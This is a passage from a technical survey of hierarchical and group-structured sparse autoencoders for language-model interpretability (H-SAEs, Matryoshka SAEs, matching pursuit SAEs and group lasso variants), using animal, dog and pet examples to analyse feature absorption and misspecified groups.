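Disjoint groups suit a concept such as the weekdays, where one group is active when any weekday is present and the position within its subspace identifies the day. For animal and dog, they have the same problem as the disjoint group lasso, because separate groups leave the two concepts unlinked, and selecting a shared group shows only that something in the family is present.

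The position within the group must then distinguish a general animal text at v from a dog text at v + r and a wolf text at v + r′. The pattern of zeros can't distinguish them, because a selected group generally has no zeros. Rotating the axes within the subspace changes neither the selection nor the reconstruction, so no single coordinate has to represent "animal" or "dog". One of SASA's groups in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the subspace. These categories are visible in a plot, but they all have the same support. The group's size is also a limit, since six dimensions can represent only animal and five independent differences.

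This affects how to interpret the lower absorption scores. If a parent and child share a group, the child's atom can absorb the parent's direction while the group stays active, so a score that treats the group as one unit will not reflect the absorption.

A concept with two parents, such as "dog", is harder still because it would have to belong to both the "animal" and "pet" groups. The training methods allow different groups to learn subspaces that share a direction, such as one spanned by v and r and another by v and r′. But the shared direction makes the largest cosine between the subspaces 1, which violates the coherence condition in Dalili and Mahdavi's model. Tournament Top-K would probably treat the pair as a split concept and not activate both groups for a text about a dog and a wolf.

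Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity is the wrong prior for language and expect hierarchical or overlapping geometry to need a different one. None of the methods above applies an overlapping, latent or tree-structured group lasso to language model activations. Liao and colleagues' penalty comes closest, but its groups are disjoint sets of image patches. The subspace methods could be adapted to the latent group lasso by using ancestor groups and keeping all copies of an atom identical during training. However, the groups would then have different sizes, which Jerpelea and Ananthram tried without success, and someone would have to supply the list of groups.

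## Sparse autoencoders with a fixed hierarchy

Several SAE designs fix only the shape of the hierarchy, such as the number of levels and the number of features in each, so they need no list of groups. Training then determines where each concept goes in the hierarchy, as in Jenatton and colleagues' tree-structured dictionaries. These SAEs build the hierarchy into the encoder or the reconstruction error instead of adding a group lasso penalty to the loss, and this changes what the code can express.

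### A small autoencoder behind every feature

The H-SAE (hierarchical sparse autoencoder) of Muchane and colleagues has two levels. The top level is a TopK SAE, and each of its features has a small autoencoder of its own, whose features are called sub-features here. An activation x passes through four steps:

1. The top-level encoder scores all top-level features and keeps the k highest.
2. For each kept feature, a matrix projects x down to a few dimensions (four or eight in the experiments).
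3. The feature's small autoencoder scores its sub-features in that subspace and keeps only the highest.
4. A second matrix maps the result back to full width, and the decoder adds it to the contribution of the feature's own atom.

This copies the geometry that Park and colleagues found. The top-level atom holds v, the direction of animal, and the small autoencoder holds differences such as r for dog. The main part of the loss is

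‖x − x̂‖² + 0.1 ‖x − x̂_top‖²

where x̂ is the full reconstruction and x̂_top uses the top-level atoms alone. The second term is there to make top-level features meaningful in their own right. There are two smaller terms, an L1 penalty and a penalty that discourages one top-level feature's encoder from responding to another's atom. Neither seemed necessary for learning a hierarchy in Muchane and colleagues' tests, though the second keeps features from falling permanently silent.

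The classical method closest to the H-SAE is the tree penalty that counts active groups, with a fixed limit on the count in place of λ. But the H-SAE limits only the number of active top-level features, so a sub-feature doesn't count toward the limit once its parent is active. The H-SAE also allows only one active sub-feature per parent, so siblings can't be active together. Neither the overlapping nor the latent group lasso can enforce this exclusivity.

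Every active parent has exactly one selected sub-feature. The encoder uses a "leaky" ReLU, which lets small negative values through, so some sub-feature is non-zero even in a text about animals in general. Distinguishing {animal} from {animal, dog} therefore requires the sub-feature's strength, not just the pattern of zeros. In a trained H-SAE, sub-features irrelevant to a word usually had values close to zero.

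### Where a merged atom would go

Since sub-features are free, the H-SAE removes the saving that causes absorption in a TopK SAE. Take the dog text with activation v + r again, with both directions of length one. All three arrangements below reconstruct it exactly and use one top-level place, so only the top-level error separates them:

| Arrangement | Error with top level alone | Contribution to the loss |
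|---|---|---|
| v on top, r as its sub-feature | 1 | 0.1 |
| v on top, merged atom as its sub-feature | 2 | 0.2 |
| Merged atom as a top-level feature | 0 | 0 |

The extra term discourages putting a merged atom in dog's place, because animal's coefficient would then be zero on dog texts. But it also favors absorption when the merged atom is at the top level. The tree penalty had the same weakness when the merged atom could become a root. In the H-SAE, only the limited number of top-level features discourages moving the merged atom there, so one would expect more absorption as the top level gets wider.

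Muchane and colleagues trained hierarchical sparse autoencoders (H-SAEs) on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. The H-SAEs had 32 active top-level features, with 16 or 64 sub-features for each. On the first-letter test, the H-SAE showed less feature absorption than a TopK SAE. Its absorption still rose with width, but more slowly than the TopK SAE's.

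The H-SAE also explained more variance and disturbed Gemma's predictions less. With 64 sub-features per parent, it matched a standard SAE that needs four times as much computation. The second level adds little computation because only 32 small autoencoders run on each token. With 16,384 top-level features and 16 sub-features each, the H-SAE has 262,144 sub-features, yet the projections add less than 2% to the multiplications in the top-level encoder. However, an H-SAE code has up to 64 non-zeros, compared with 32 in the standard code, so some improvement in reconstruction was to be expected.

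Another test compared the eight strongest features on the last token of English sentences and of their French, Spanish and German translations. An English sentence and its French translation shared 3.8 of the eight on average, compared with 3.1 for the standard SAE. The other language pairs improved by similar amounts. This suggests that the top-level features are somewhat more general, as intended.

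The subspaces may be too small for some families. If the differences for 16 species were perpendicular and equally long, a four-dimensional subspace could capture at most a quarter of their total squared length. The simplex that Park and colleagues predict for exclusive siblings would not fit either, because a simplex in four dimensions can represent at most five categories.

Training on Euclidean reconstruction error may also handicap H-SAEs. When Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on Gemma's unembeddings, they found meaningful features only after whitening the unembeddings. They scaled the layer-20 activations to unit length but did not whiten them.

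The example parent-child pairs are often related by topic rather than by implication. A feature for marriage has sub-features for engagement and divorce, but a divorce isn't a kind of marriage. A feature for the San Francisco Bay Area has a sub-feature for Stanford, and a feature for airports has one for the word "airport". The gate only requires the parent to fire whenever the child does, and a parent with a broad enough topic can meet that requirement for many unrelated reasons.

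### Dog under two parents

Each sub-feature in an H-SAE belongs to one parent. If animal and pet are both top-level features, dog needs two sub-features, one under each, while wolf needs one under animal. This resembles the duplicated atoms of the latent group lasso with one group per parent-child pair, and gives the same "either parent" rule. A stray dog can activate dog under animal, and a robot dog can activate it under pet. Of the 11 supports that this rule allows, the H-SAE excludes only {animal, dog, wolf}, because without pet, dog and wolf would both have to be active under animal, and each parent can have only one active sub-feature.

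The latent group lasso and the H-SAE combine the copies differently. The latent group lasso chooses both parts of dog's coefficient together, so that they add up to the right total. In an H-SAE, each small autoencoder computes its output from the same activation, without using the other's output. Let p be pet's direction. A stray dog has activation v + r, a robot dog p + r, and a pet dog v + p + r. If each copy returns all of r, the reconstructions are correct for the stray dog and the robot dog, but the pet dog's contains 2r instead of r.

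Suppose 80% of dog texts are about pet dogs, 10% about strays and 10% about robots, and each copy multiplies the r it finds by the same fixed factor. A factor of 0.53 gives the lowest average squared error. The two copies then add up to 1.06r for a pet dog, which is almost right, but a stray or a robot activates only one copy and gets 0.53r. Each copy can correct for this by also measuring the other parent. If animal's copy subtracts half of pet's strength and pet's copy subtracts half of animal's, the total is exactly r for all three kinds of text. When strengths vary from text to text, a fixed correction is only approximate.

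No constraint keeps the two copies the same, so their atoms can also diverge. Someone who wants to know whether a text is about a dog has to discover that two sub-features under different parents represent the same concept, and only then can add their coefficients, as one does after solving the latent group lasso.

Muchane and colleagues' examples from the unembeddings show a similar division. The word "Queen" activates one top-level feature for words like "king", another for words like "woman" or "girl", and a third for words beginning with "qu". Each has its own sub-features, such as royalty or crowns under "king". The sub-features under "king" were almost inactive, so the top-level "king" and "woman" features account for nearly all of the word's representation, and no single feature stands for "queen".

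### A third level

A two-level H-SAE can't represent a three-level chain such as animal, dog, poodle. In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) use a similar autoencoder to add levels below concepts that people have labelled. They start from an image classifier that is trained to recognise coarse concepts and produces a vector for each one. Their autoencoder splits these vectors into sub-concepts, and each sub-concept into finer ones, with every finer feature gated by its parent. Several finer features can be active under one parent at once. In principle one could keep attaching autoencoders to add more levels, but Hill and colleagues tested only two discovered levels.

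The images were artificial kitchen scenes in which ingredients came in different varieties, such as red apples. The score was the probability that the method ranks a random image with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The method identified varieties about as accurately as ingredients, with average scores of 0.79 and 0.80. These averages exclude discovered concepts that matched no known concept with a score above 0.7.

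These results come from vectors that already correspond to a labelled concept. Splitting "fruit" into "apples" and "red apples" is easier when a classifier has isolated "fruit" than when "fruit" is one of dozens of concepts in a language model's activation. The concepts also form trees, so a concept with several parents, such as "dog", would again need a copy under each one.

### Nested dictionaries

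A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, has no gates. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the features in a fixed order and require the first few to reconstruct the activation without the rest, then a longer initial run of features, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The loss adds up the errors:

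Σ ‖x − D₁…ₘ z₁…ₘ‖²

Here the sum runs over the chosen lengths m, and D₁…ₘ and z₁…ₘ are the first m atoms and coefficients. The formula omits the decoder's bias. The encoder computes a single code, so a feature has the same coefficient at every length.

Suppose the atom for animal is in the inner dictionary and the atom for dog is only in the full one. With the faithful atoms v and r, the inner error on the dog text is 1 and the full error is 0. If dog's atom absorbs animal's direction and animal's atom stops firing, the full error is still 0, but the inner error rises to 2. Absorption would also reduce an L1 penalty on the full code by 0.59λ. With equal weights on the two errors, absorption therefore lowers the total loss only if λ exceeds about 1.7.

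Like the tree-structured group lasso, this loss treats features differently by level, but through the error rather than the penalty. An early feature appears in more error terms than a late one. The lengths form a single chain, and no term connects dog to animal in particular. Dog can fire without animal, although leaving animal out increases the loss when animal's direction is present.

The protection against absorption depends on where the features are in the dictionary. As with the inverted tree, putting a merged atom first and the animal atom second gives a lower loss if more than half of all animal texts are about dogs. And if animal and dog enter the dictionary at the same length, every error term includes both or neither, so the argument against absorption no longer applies. In Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment, the lengths were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. More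 than half of the features therefore enter only at the last length, and the loss does not keep them from absorbing one another.

### Evidence for nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data with 20 concepts arranged in a tree, each with its own direction in 20 dimensions. A standard L1 SAE absorbed parent features into their children. The Matryoshka SAE recovered directions close to the true ones, and its parent features kept firing alongside their children.

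They then trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 500 million tokens. The table compares them with BatchTopK SAEs at an average of 40 active features per token:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Absorption falls substantially and accuracy drops slightly, but training takes about 50% longer. The training data and settings were the same for both, which makes the comparison fairer than most.

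Changes to the loss show that the nested errors reduce absorption. When Bussmann and colleagues weighted the error at each dictionary length by the number of features that length adds, which favours the full dictionary, reconstruction improved but absorption got worse. Using three lengths instead of five had much the same effect. With ten lengths, absorption fell slightly further, but the reconstructed activations damaged the model's predictions more and the features became harder to explain.

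In a smaller Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 features, 22 of the 32 features active on an average token were among the first 2,304. An early feature therefore fires on about 1% of tokens on average, and a later one on about 0.03%. Because early features fire so much more often, high activation coverage by one of them is weak evidence that it is a parent.

Bussmann and colleagues also tested models trained only on chess or Othello games, where the true state of the board is known. Matryoshka SAEs represented the board about as well as other SAEs when few features were active, and slightly worse when many were. This is weak evidence against the method, because facts about individual squares probably form little of a hierarchy. But it suggests that nesting does not generally improve how well SAEs find true concepts.

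Hedging explains part of this drawback, because each inner dictionary is a narrow SAE. Chanin and colleagues give each level's error an adjustable weight to trade absorption against hedging. Setting the weight to zero on every inner level gives an ordinary SAE. Nested training also doesn't determine which features an SAE learns. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the features can differ between runs or sparsity levels.

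The SAE can represent dog's two parents, animal and pet, as early features and dog as a single later feature. Together they reconstruct stray, robot and pet dogs without copies of the dog feature. However, the SAE does not record which features are the parents. Bussmann and colleagues drew trees for ordinary SAEs of increasing size, trained on a small model of children's stories, and had to infer the links between parents and children from how similarly features fired. Some features had several parents, so the result was a graph rather than a tree, and the researchers kept only each feature's most similar parent to make it readable.

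### Nested sparsity levels

*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) uses the Matryoshka name for a different kind of nesting. Every level can use all the features, but the levels differ in how many may be active. The SAE applies TopK several times to the same scores, doubling k each time, so the features active at a small k are also active at any larger k. Training minimises a weighted sum of the reconstruction errors at each k. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) trains on every k up to a maximum in much the same way.

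This method uses plain L0 sparsity with several budgets and no groups. It ranks features by their strength on each input, so nothing requires animal to come before dog. The small budgets can encourage absorption. If the budget leaves only one atom for the dog, the merged atom reconstructs v + r exactly, while v alone leaves an error of 1. Training at one large k would allow both v and r. Zaigrajew and colleagues' "reverse" weighting puts the most weight on the smallest budgets, which further encourages absorption.

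The SAEs that Zaigrajew and colleagues trained reconstruct CLIP's image vectors very accurately. With reverse weighting and 6,144 features, less than 1% of the variance remained unexplained. But about 17% of the features, or roughly 1,050, were active on an average image, which is more than the 768 dimensions of the image vector. As evidence of hierarchy, the paper reports that reconstruction keeps improving as features are added from the strongest to the weakest. This shows that the SAE works at many sparsity levels, but not that the strong features are general and the weak ones specific.

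### Choosing features one at a time

The SAEs described so far score every top-level feature against the original activation. The matching pursuit SAE, or MP-SAE, scores them against whatever is still unexplained. *From Flat to Hierarchical* builds it from a classical greedy algorithm. The encoder starts with the activation as its residual and then repeats three steps:

1. Find the atom with the largest inner product with the residual.
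2. Add that inner product to the atom's coefficient.
3. Subtract the atom's contribution from the residual.

If the atoms have length one, the new residual is exactly perpendicular to the atom just chosen. It may not be perpendicular to earlier atoms, although it nearly was in the experiments. The encoder doesn't refit all the coefficients after each step, unlike the greedy method that Eldar and colleagues analyse. The MP-SAE has no groups, so its classical counterpart is ordinary L0 sparse coding.

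It is connected to hierarchies through conditional orthogonality, the earlier rule that atoms from different levels are perpendicular. Atoms on the same level, such as those for dog and wolf, may be similar.

The encoder does not prevent absorption. If the dictionary contains the merged atom (v + r)/√2, its score on the dog text is 1.41, compared with 1 for v, so the encoder picks it first and stops. Any advantage has to come from training. Suppose animal has strength 2 and dog strength 1, so the activation is 2v + r. With the atoms v and r, two steps give an exact code. With v and the merged atom, the encoder picks the merged atom first and then v, which leaves a squared error of 0.25. These two atoms can represent the activation exactly, but the greedy method doesn't find that code in two steps. Training on varying strengths therefore favours perpendicular atoms, whereas the earlier calculation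 under L1 still favoured a mixed atom.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* tests this on a tree like the one in Bussmann and colleagues' experiment, with 11 parents, three of which have three children each. The experiment varies how similar the directions on the same level are:

- With cosines of 0 or 0.3, the MP-SAE recovered the true directions and codes exactly, while the L1 and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed.
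- At 0.6, it recovered the similarity between siblings only partly.
- At 0.9, every method got worse. The MP-SAE kept the levels apart but lost the similarity between siblings.

The Matryoshka SAEs performed worse here than in Bussmann and colleagues' test. They sometimes avoided absorption, but they made sibling atoms point away from each other. Two of the four runs shown for perpendicular directions failed. Shorter training may explain the difference, because these SAEs were trained for 15,000 steps and the original ones for 40,000.

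The data also suit matching pursuit unusually well. They have 20 directions in 20 dimensions and no noise. In the easiest setting the directions are all perpendicular, so a greedy encoder with the right atoms always chooses correctly. The MP-SAE also runs until it has explained almost all of the input, while the other SAEs have to meet a fixed average sparsity. A language model has far more concepts than dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular, and an early wrong choice affects every later step.

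The language experiments in *From Flat to Hierarchical* use a four-layer model with about a million parameters. The atoms that the MP-SAE used together were less similar to each other than those that other SAEs used together, even though the atoms in its dictionary as a whole were more similar. This is consistent with conditional orthogonality but doesn't show that the atoms form levels. *Tree SAE* reports that on GPT-2 Small, MP-SAEs reconstruct best but have more feature absorption than plain TopK SAEs. MP-SAEs are also slow if implemented directly, since a code with 100 features requires 100 passes over the dictionary.

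### Hard gates and soft penalties

An H-SAE does not let a child feature be active without its parent, a tree penalty raises the penalty on the child, and Matryoshka and MP-SAEs do not link the two. These differences matter most when the evidence for the parent is weak. Suppose the atoms for animal and dog are perpendicular, dog has a score of 3, λ is 1 and codes are non-negative. An L0 penalty then keeps an unlinked feature if its score exceeds 1.41, and the hard gate below applies the same threshold to animal before it tests dog.

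| | Animal's score is 0.4 | Animal's score is −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | Neither | Neither |
| Tree penalty that counts groups | Animal 0.4, dog 3 | Dog 3 |
| Tree-structured group lasso | Animal 0.20, dog 1.02 | Dog 1.00 |
| No link | Dog 3 | Dog 3 |

With the tree penalties, strong evidence for dog can activate animal as well. The gate instead blocks dog when the evidence for animal is too weak. In practice an H-SAE can learn to avoid this, since animal's encoder can respond to r as well as v. The animal feature then fires partly in response to evidence for dog, which is reasonable when the text is about actual dogs but misleading when it is about hot dogs.

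When the score for animal is negative, both tree penalties can let dog fire without animal, the same gap already described for non-negative codes. These violations are visible in the activations, and if they are frequent despite the extra penalty, the assumed hierarchy is probably wrong for those texts. A hard gate hides this evidence because it keeps activation coverage at 100% regardless of the data.

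Gates also affect training, because a sub-feature learns only from texts on which its parent is active. A sub-feature that starts under an unsuitable parent may never learn anything. Muchane and colleagues report that well under 1% of features went unused, but *Tree SAE*, which uses hard gates over several levels, attributes its many dead features to the rigid gating and suggests softer gates. A tree-structured group lasso in the encoder would be one way to soften them, since a child could still receive a training signal while its parent is at zero.

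## When the groups are wrong

All the methods so far depend on a structure that someone chose or that training produced. The groups are misspecified if they don't match the structure that generated the data. The table lists six ways this can happen, using the graph in which dog has the parents animal and pet, while wolf has only animal.

| Mistake | Example | Mechanism | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
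| Groups too large | Ten species in one group | The whole group is active or inactive | Species that the text doesn't mention fire weakly |
| Groups too small | Four concepts that always occur together, split into two pairs | The penalty treats the pairs as unrelated | One pair is missing when the evidence is weak |
| Wrong parent | Wolf under pet | An active child removes the parent's threshold | Pet fires faintly on wolf texts |
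| Missing second parent | Dog under animal only | Pet has to pass its full threshold | Pet is missing from some texts about pet dogs |
| Tree imposed on a graph | Pet moved under animal, so that every concept has at most one parent | An active pet feature activates animal | Animal fires on robot toys |
| Bad weights | Large groups too cheap | The penalty never selects some supports | The selected groups all have similar sizes |

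### Groups that are too large

Suppose ten species form one group, their atoms are perpendicular, and a text mentions only a dog. Dog's score is 4, and the other nine scores are noise with a typical size of 0.3. For a fair comparison, the lasso and the group lasso each get the threshold at which noise alone activates an empty group 1% of the time. That threshold is 0.99 on each score for the lasso and 1.45 on the length of the group's score vector for the group lasso.

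The lasso then gives 3.0 for dog and zero for the rest. The group lasso gives 2.6 for dog and about 0.19, positive or negative, for each of the other nine, so the code for a dog text contains ten species. The total squared error of the coefficients depends on how many of the ten are really present:

| Active species (score 4 each) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
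| Group lasso | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The group lasso's error is more than twice the lasso's when one of the ten is active, but it is lower than the lasso's once three are active.

Huang and Zhang prove bounds with the same pattern. Their bound for the group lasso counts every coefficient in an active group, including the zeros. If there are m groups of ten and each active group has one nonzero coefficient, each active group adds 10 + ln m to the group lasso's bound but only 2.3 + ln m to the lasso's. They regard this as a basic drawback of the group lasso, because λ has to be large enough to suppress the noise of a whole group, and the resulting shrinkage remains no matter how the true values are distributed within the group.

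They also reran their simulation with 64 non-zeros and 192 measurements, using groups of 16 instead of four, so only a quarter of each active group was non-zero. In one run, the group lasso's error was 0.67 times the length of the true code, compared with 0.04 with the correct groups and 0.36 for the lasso. Ignoring constants, the bound for the group lasso would still have been lower with the wrong groups than the bound for the lasso (311 compared with 399). But the active groups contained 256 coefficients, more than the 192 measurements, so even knowing which groups were active would not have determined the code.

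Groups that are too small do less harm than groups that are too large. When Huang and Zhang varied the group size, the group lasso performed worse only once the groups were larger than the true blocks of four. Smaller groups can still cover the support exactly, and they lose only some of the benefit of grouping.

### Groups that are only sometimes full

A group can also be right for some inputs and wrong for others. In *Simultaneous support recovery in high dimensions*, Negahban and Wainwright (2009) calculate how often both coefficients in a group of two must be non-zero for the grouping to be useful. They solve two regressions together, each with s non-zero coefficients, and group the two coefficients that belong to the same variable. The regressions share a fraction α of their supports (the variables with non-zero coefficients). Kaushik and colleagues similarly group a feature's coefficients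 for an image and its caption.

Their penalty adds up the larger absolute value in each group. For random measurements, the table gives the number of observations needed to recover both supports, as a multiple of s times a logarithm that is nearly the same in every row:

| Shared part of the support, α | 0 | 0.3 | 2/3 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, each regression separately | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
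| Groups, equal strengths (4 − 3α) | 4 | 3.1 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Groups, unequal strengths (at least 4 − 2α) | 4 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2 |

Grouping helps only if the supports overlap by more than two thirds, the point at which half of the active groups have both members active. With no overlap, grouping doubles the number of observations needed.

The last row applies when all the shared coefficients differ in size by more than λ between the two regressions. Grouping then never does better than the lasso, even if the supports are identical, because this penalty favours equal values within a group. The strength of "animal" surely varies from one text to another, so this norm looks like a poor choice for activations. The two-thirds figure is specific to this norm, and Negahban and Wainwright cite parallel work in which using Euclidean lengths reduces the number of observations needed by up to half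 for two regressions.

### A child under the wrong parent

Suppose someone places wolf under pet. Under the tree penalty, an active child removes the kink that would keep its parent at zero, even if the parent is the wrong one. With scores of 3 for wolf and 0.2 for pet, λ = 1 and unit weights, the solution is 1.0 for wolf and 0.10 for pet. Setting pet to 0.10 raises the penalty by only 0.005, compared with 0.10 if wolf were inactive. The latent penalty with the group {pet, wolf} and weight √2 gives pet almost the same value, 0.11. The tree penalty that counts active groups leaves pet at its full 0.2, because wolf already makes pet's group active.

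The false parent can become active even without noise. Shrinkage leaves about two units of wolf's direction unexplained, so if the two atoms' cosine is 0.1, pet gets a score of about 0.2 on every wolf text. If the cosine is −0.1 and codes are non-negative, pet stays at zero. Unrelated atoms are about equally likely to have a positive or negative cosine, so without noise roughly half of all wrong parents would show perfect activation coverage and the other half none. *Tree SAE* also presents pairs of features that pass the coverage test but have unrelated meanings. This is another reason to check the parent's strength as well as its coverage.

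A hard gate, as in the SAEs of Muchane et al. and Hill et al., fails differently. If the pet feature never fires on wolf texts, a wolf sub-feature under it dies, and another feature has to represent wolves.

But if pet fires on some wolf texts by chance, training can broaden it. Suppose pet fires at 0.5 on a wolf text. This adds an error of 0.25 in pet's direction but opens the gate for wolf's own direction, which removes an error of 1. The wolf sub-feature's atom can also learn to subtract the unwanted 0.5, leaving no error. The parent now fires on both pets and wolves, and the gate guarantees perfect coverage. Both outcomes are deductions from how the gate works, not experimental results, so it is unclear which is more common.

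### Missing links and forced trees

If the graph lists animal as dog's only parent, an active dog feature does not help keep pet active. Suppose a text about a pet dog gives pet a score of 0.8. With λ = 1, the correct graph keeps pet active, but without the link pet becomes zero, as it would under the plain lasso. A false link is worse because it creates an error that the lasso would not make, so there is reason to leave out doubtful links.

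The loss can be larger when the dictionary is also learned. Suppose pet's direction has strength 1 in 80% of dog texts, but the pet feature is inactive on all of them. The dog atom with the lowest error then includes 0.8 of pet's direction, which reduces the average squared error along that direction from 0.8 to 0.16. As a result, the SAE wrongly adds most of pet's direction to its reconstructions of texts about strays.

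Each way of forcing the graph into a tree introduces a different error. Dropping one of dog's parents has the effects just described. Moving pet under animal means that a text about a toy robot dog activates pet, which removes animal's threshold, so animal can fire faintly too. Copying dog under both parents preserves the information but splits the concept between two features, as in the H-SAE.

### Weights that cannot compensate for size

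Weights can only partly correct for differences in group size. In another of Huang and Zhang's simulations, 32 groups were large and 32 had a single coefficient. The group lasso did better than the lasso when all four active groups were large and when only two were, but worse when all four were single coefficients.

Obozinski and colleagues met the same limit in their breast cancer data. They removed every pathway with 50 or more genes, because very large groups allow many genes to be selected for a small penalty. In their view, no weighting can correct for size differences as extreme as groups of two alongside groups of a hundred. A chain of ancestors rarely has that many members, but a group that holds a whole family of species could.

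### Mixing group and single-coefficient penalties

*Sparse Group Selection Through Co-Adaptive Penalties* (2011) gives inaccurate groups as one reason to allow zeros inside an active group. The simplest way is the sparse group lasso, which *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso* (2010) writes as

λ‖z‖₁ + λ_g Σ ‖z_g‖

In the ten-species example with both thresholds set to 0.5, soft-thresholding first reduces dog to 3.5 and the noise to zero, and the group step then reduces dog to 3.0. This matches the lasso's result, with only a slightly higher chance of activating an empty group. If all ten species are active, the squared error is 4.3, between the group lasso's 2.1 and the lasso's 9.7.

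In *Sparse Group Lasso*, Cai, Zhang and Zhou (2019) work out how many observations this penalty needs with a random dictionary and no noise. For 7,373 groups of ten atoms, a dictionary about the size of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained, with 20 active groups and one active member in each, the paper's formulas give 184 observations for the lasso, 338 for the group lasso and 244 for the sparse group lasso, ignoring constants. Cai, Zhang and Zhou also prove a lower limit on the observations needed by any mixture of the two penalties, and in this case it equals the lasso's 184. So the mixture limits the damage from bad groups, but it gains nothing over the lasso when each active group has only one active member.

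This penalty adds a second parameter to choose. In Cai and colleagues' theorem, λ_g/λ is the square root of the average number of active members per active group. The ratio is 1 if one of the ten species in each active group is active and 3.2 if all ten are, so choosing it well requires knowing how wrong the groups are. *C-HiLasso* (2010), which uses the same penalty for sparse coding, also notes that the best values depend on the application and the data.

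In a hierarchy, adding the L1 term to the tree penalty also restores the parent's kink at zero, so a false parent with a score of 0.2 can stay at zero. But a true parent with the same score stays at zero too, so the penalty no longer guarantees that an active child activates its parent.

### Adding single-coefficient groups

With the latent group lasso, one can make the rule adjustable by adding a group for the child alone. Let the groups be {pet}, {wolf} and {pet, wolf}, with weight 1 for the first two and w for the pair. If the atoms are perpendicular and wolf's score is large, pet's threshold is

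λ√(w² − 1)

At w = 1 the threshold is zero and the rule holds fully. At w = √2 the threshold is λ, as if the two concepts were unrelated. Between these values, an active child lowers the parent's threshold without removing it. For example, with w = 1.2 and λ = 1 the threshold is 0.66, so a false parent with a score of 0.2 stays off and a true parent with a score of 0.8 stays on, but a true parent with a score of 0.5 is missed.

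A group of ten species has one weight for the whole group, in place of the pair's weight. If that weight is 2 and the active species have equal strengths, single groups give a lower penalty for up to three species, and the whole group gives a lower penalty for five or more. A text about six species therefore activates all ten. Obozinski and colleagues show that the group's weight must be at least 3 to allow any nine species without the tenth, but above 3.16 the group becomes redundant, so a weight that allows every exception leaves the group with almost no role.

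*A Dirty Model for Multiple Sparse Regression* (Jalali, Ravikumar and Sanghavi, 2011) applies this idea to several regressions at once. It writes the coefficients as B + S, penalising B in groups and S one coefficient at a time. Obozinski and colleagues point out that this penalty is like a latent group lasso that includes both the groups and the single coefficients, except that it measures each group by its largest absolute value instead of its Euclidean length.

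In Negahban and Wainwright's setting with two regressions, the dirty model needs a sample size of 2 − α times the common factor. This is less than the lasso's 2 and the block penalty's 4 − 3α whenever the overlap α is strictly between zero and one. At an overlap of two thirds, where the other two methods tie, the dirty model needs a third fewer observations. The result assumes that shared coefficients have similar sizes, although Jalali and colleagues find that larger differences have only a weak effect. It also requires a specific ratio between the two penalties, which their theorem sets to √2 for two regressions.

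They then classified handwritten digits using 649 image features, treating each of the ten digits as a separate regression:

| Training images per digit | Dirty model | Groups only | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6% errors | 9.9% | 10.8% |
| 20 | 3.0% errors | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| 40 | 2.2% errors | 3.2% | 2.8% |

The mixture, or dirty model, performed best throughout, while groups alone did worse than the lasso at 40 images per digit. But at ten images per digit, the dirty model used 1,651 non-zero coefficients and the lasso 539. For someone who wants to read the code, two percentage points of accuracy may not justify tripling its length.

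### Adaptive weights

Another option is to fit the code twice, using the first result to set the weights for the second fit, as in the version of the latent group lasso that Percival analyses. In the example with ten species and only dog active, the group's length after the first fit is 2.7. Dividing the threshold by that length in the second fit raises dog's coefficient from 2.6 to 3.5, close to its true value of 4, but also raises the nine false coefficients from 0.19 to 0.26.

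Adaptive weights reduce shrinkage but can't correct a group's membership. A group that is zero after the first fit gets an infinite weight and stays at zero, so the second fit can't recover a concept that the wrong groups suppressed. Running the second fit also doubles the computation for each token.

### Which mistakes show in the reconstruction

With a fixed dictionary and a fixed number of active groups, reconstruction error can be lower for the more harmful mistake. Groups that are too large reduce the error because their extra coefficients fit the noise, while groups that are too small increase it because they cover less of the activation, even though they keep the support cleaner.

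A false parent also lowers the error if the penalty counts groups without shrinking them. In the wolf example, the correct hierarchy leaves the score of 0.2 for "pet" unexplained, which gives a squared error of 0.04, while the wrong hierarchy fits that score exactly. The same applies when a forced tree activates "animal" on a robot toy. Under the tree-structured group lasso, the wrong parent can increase the error through extra shrinkage, but a smaller λ would reduce that increase too.

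A missing parent raises the reconstruction error only slightly. If animal and dog have scores of 3 and pet has 0.8, dropping pet leaves 3% of the activation's squared length unexplained. A learned dictionary can remove most of that error by adding pet's direction to dog's atom. Under a hard gate, a dead child raises the error unless another feature replaces the child, but a broadened parent may not raise the error.

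Bad weights can improve the reconstruction while making the recovered support worse. Obozinski and colleagues chose λ for each weighting by its prediction error on held-out data. With 50 samples and 200 variables, weights of √k gave an average squared prediction error of 8.3 and a recovery error of 0.27. Weights of k^¼ reduced the prediction error to 1.7 but raised the recovery error to 0.34. With 100 samples and 100 variables, √k and equal weights had prediction errors of 0.07 and 0.09, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs, but their recovery errors were 0.11 and 0.38.

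## Learning the groups from data

A dictionary with tens of thousands of atoms is too large to group correctly by hand, so the groups have to be learned from data. Reconstruction error is a poor guide because it can fall as the groups get worse. Statisticians have instead looked for patterns that repeat across many problems. Methods for language models mostly infer groups from which features fire together, but they rely on codes that may already be wrong.

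### Groups that repeat across many problems

A single code can't reveal its groups. If animal and dog are both active in one text, they may form a group or may have occurred together by chance. The classical methods therefore all rely on repetition across many codes.

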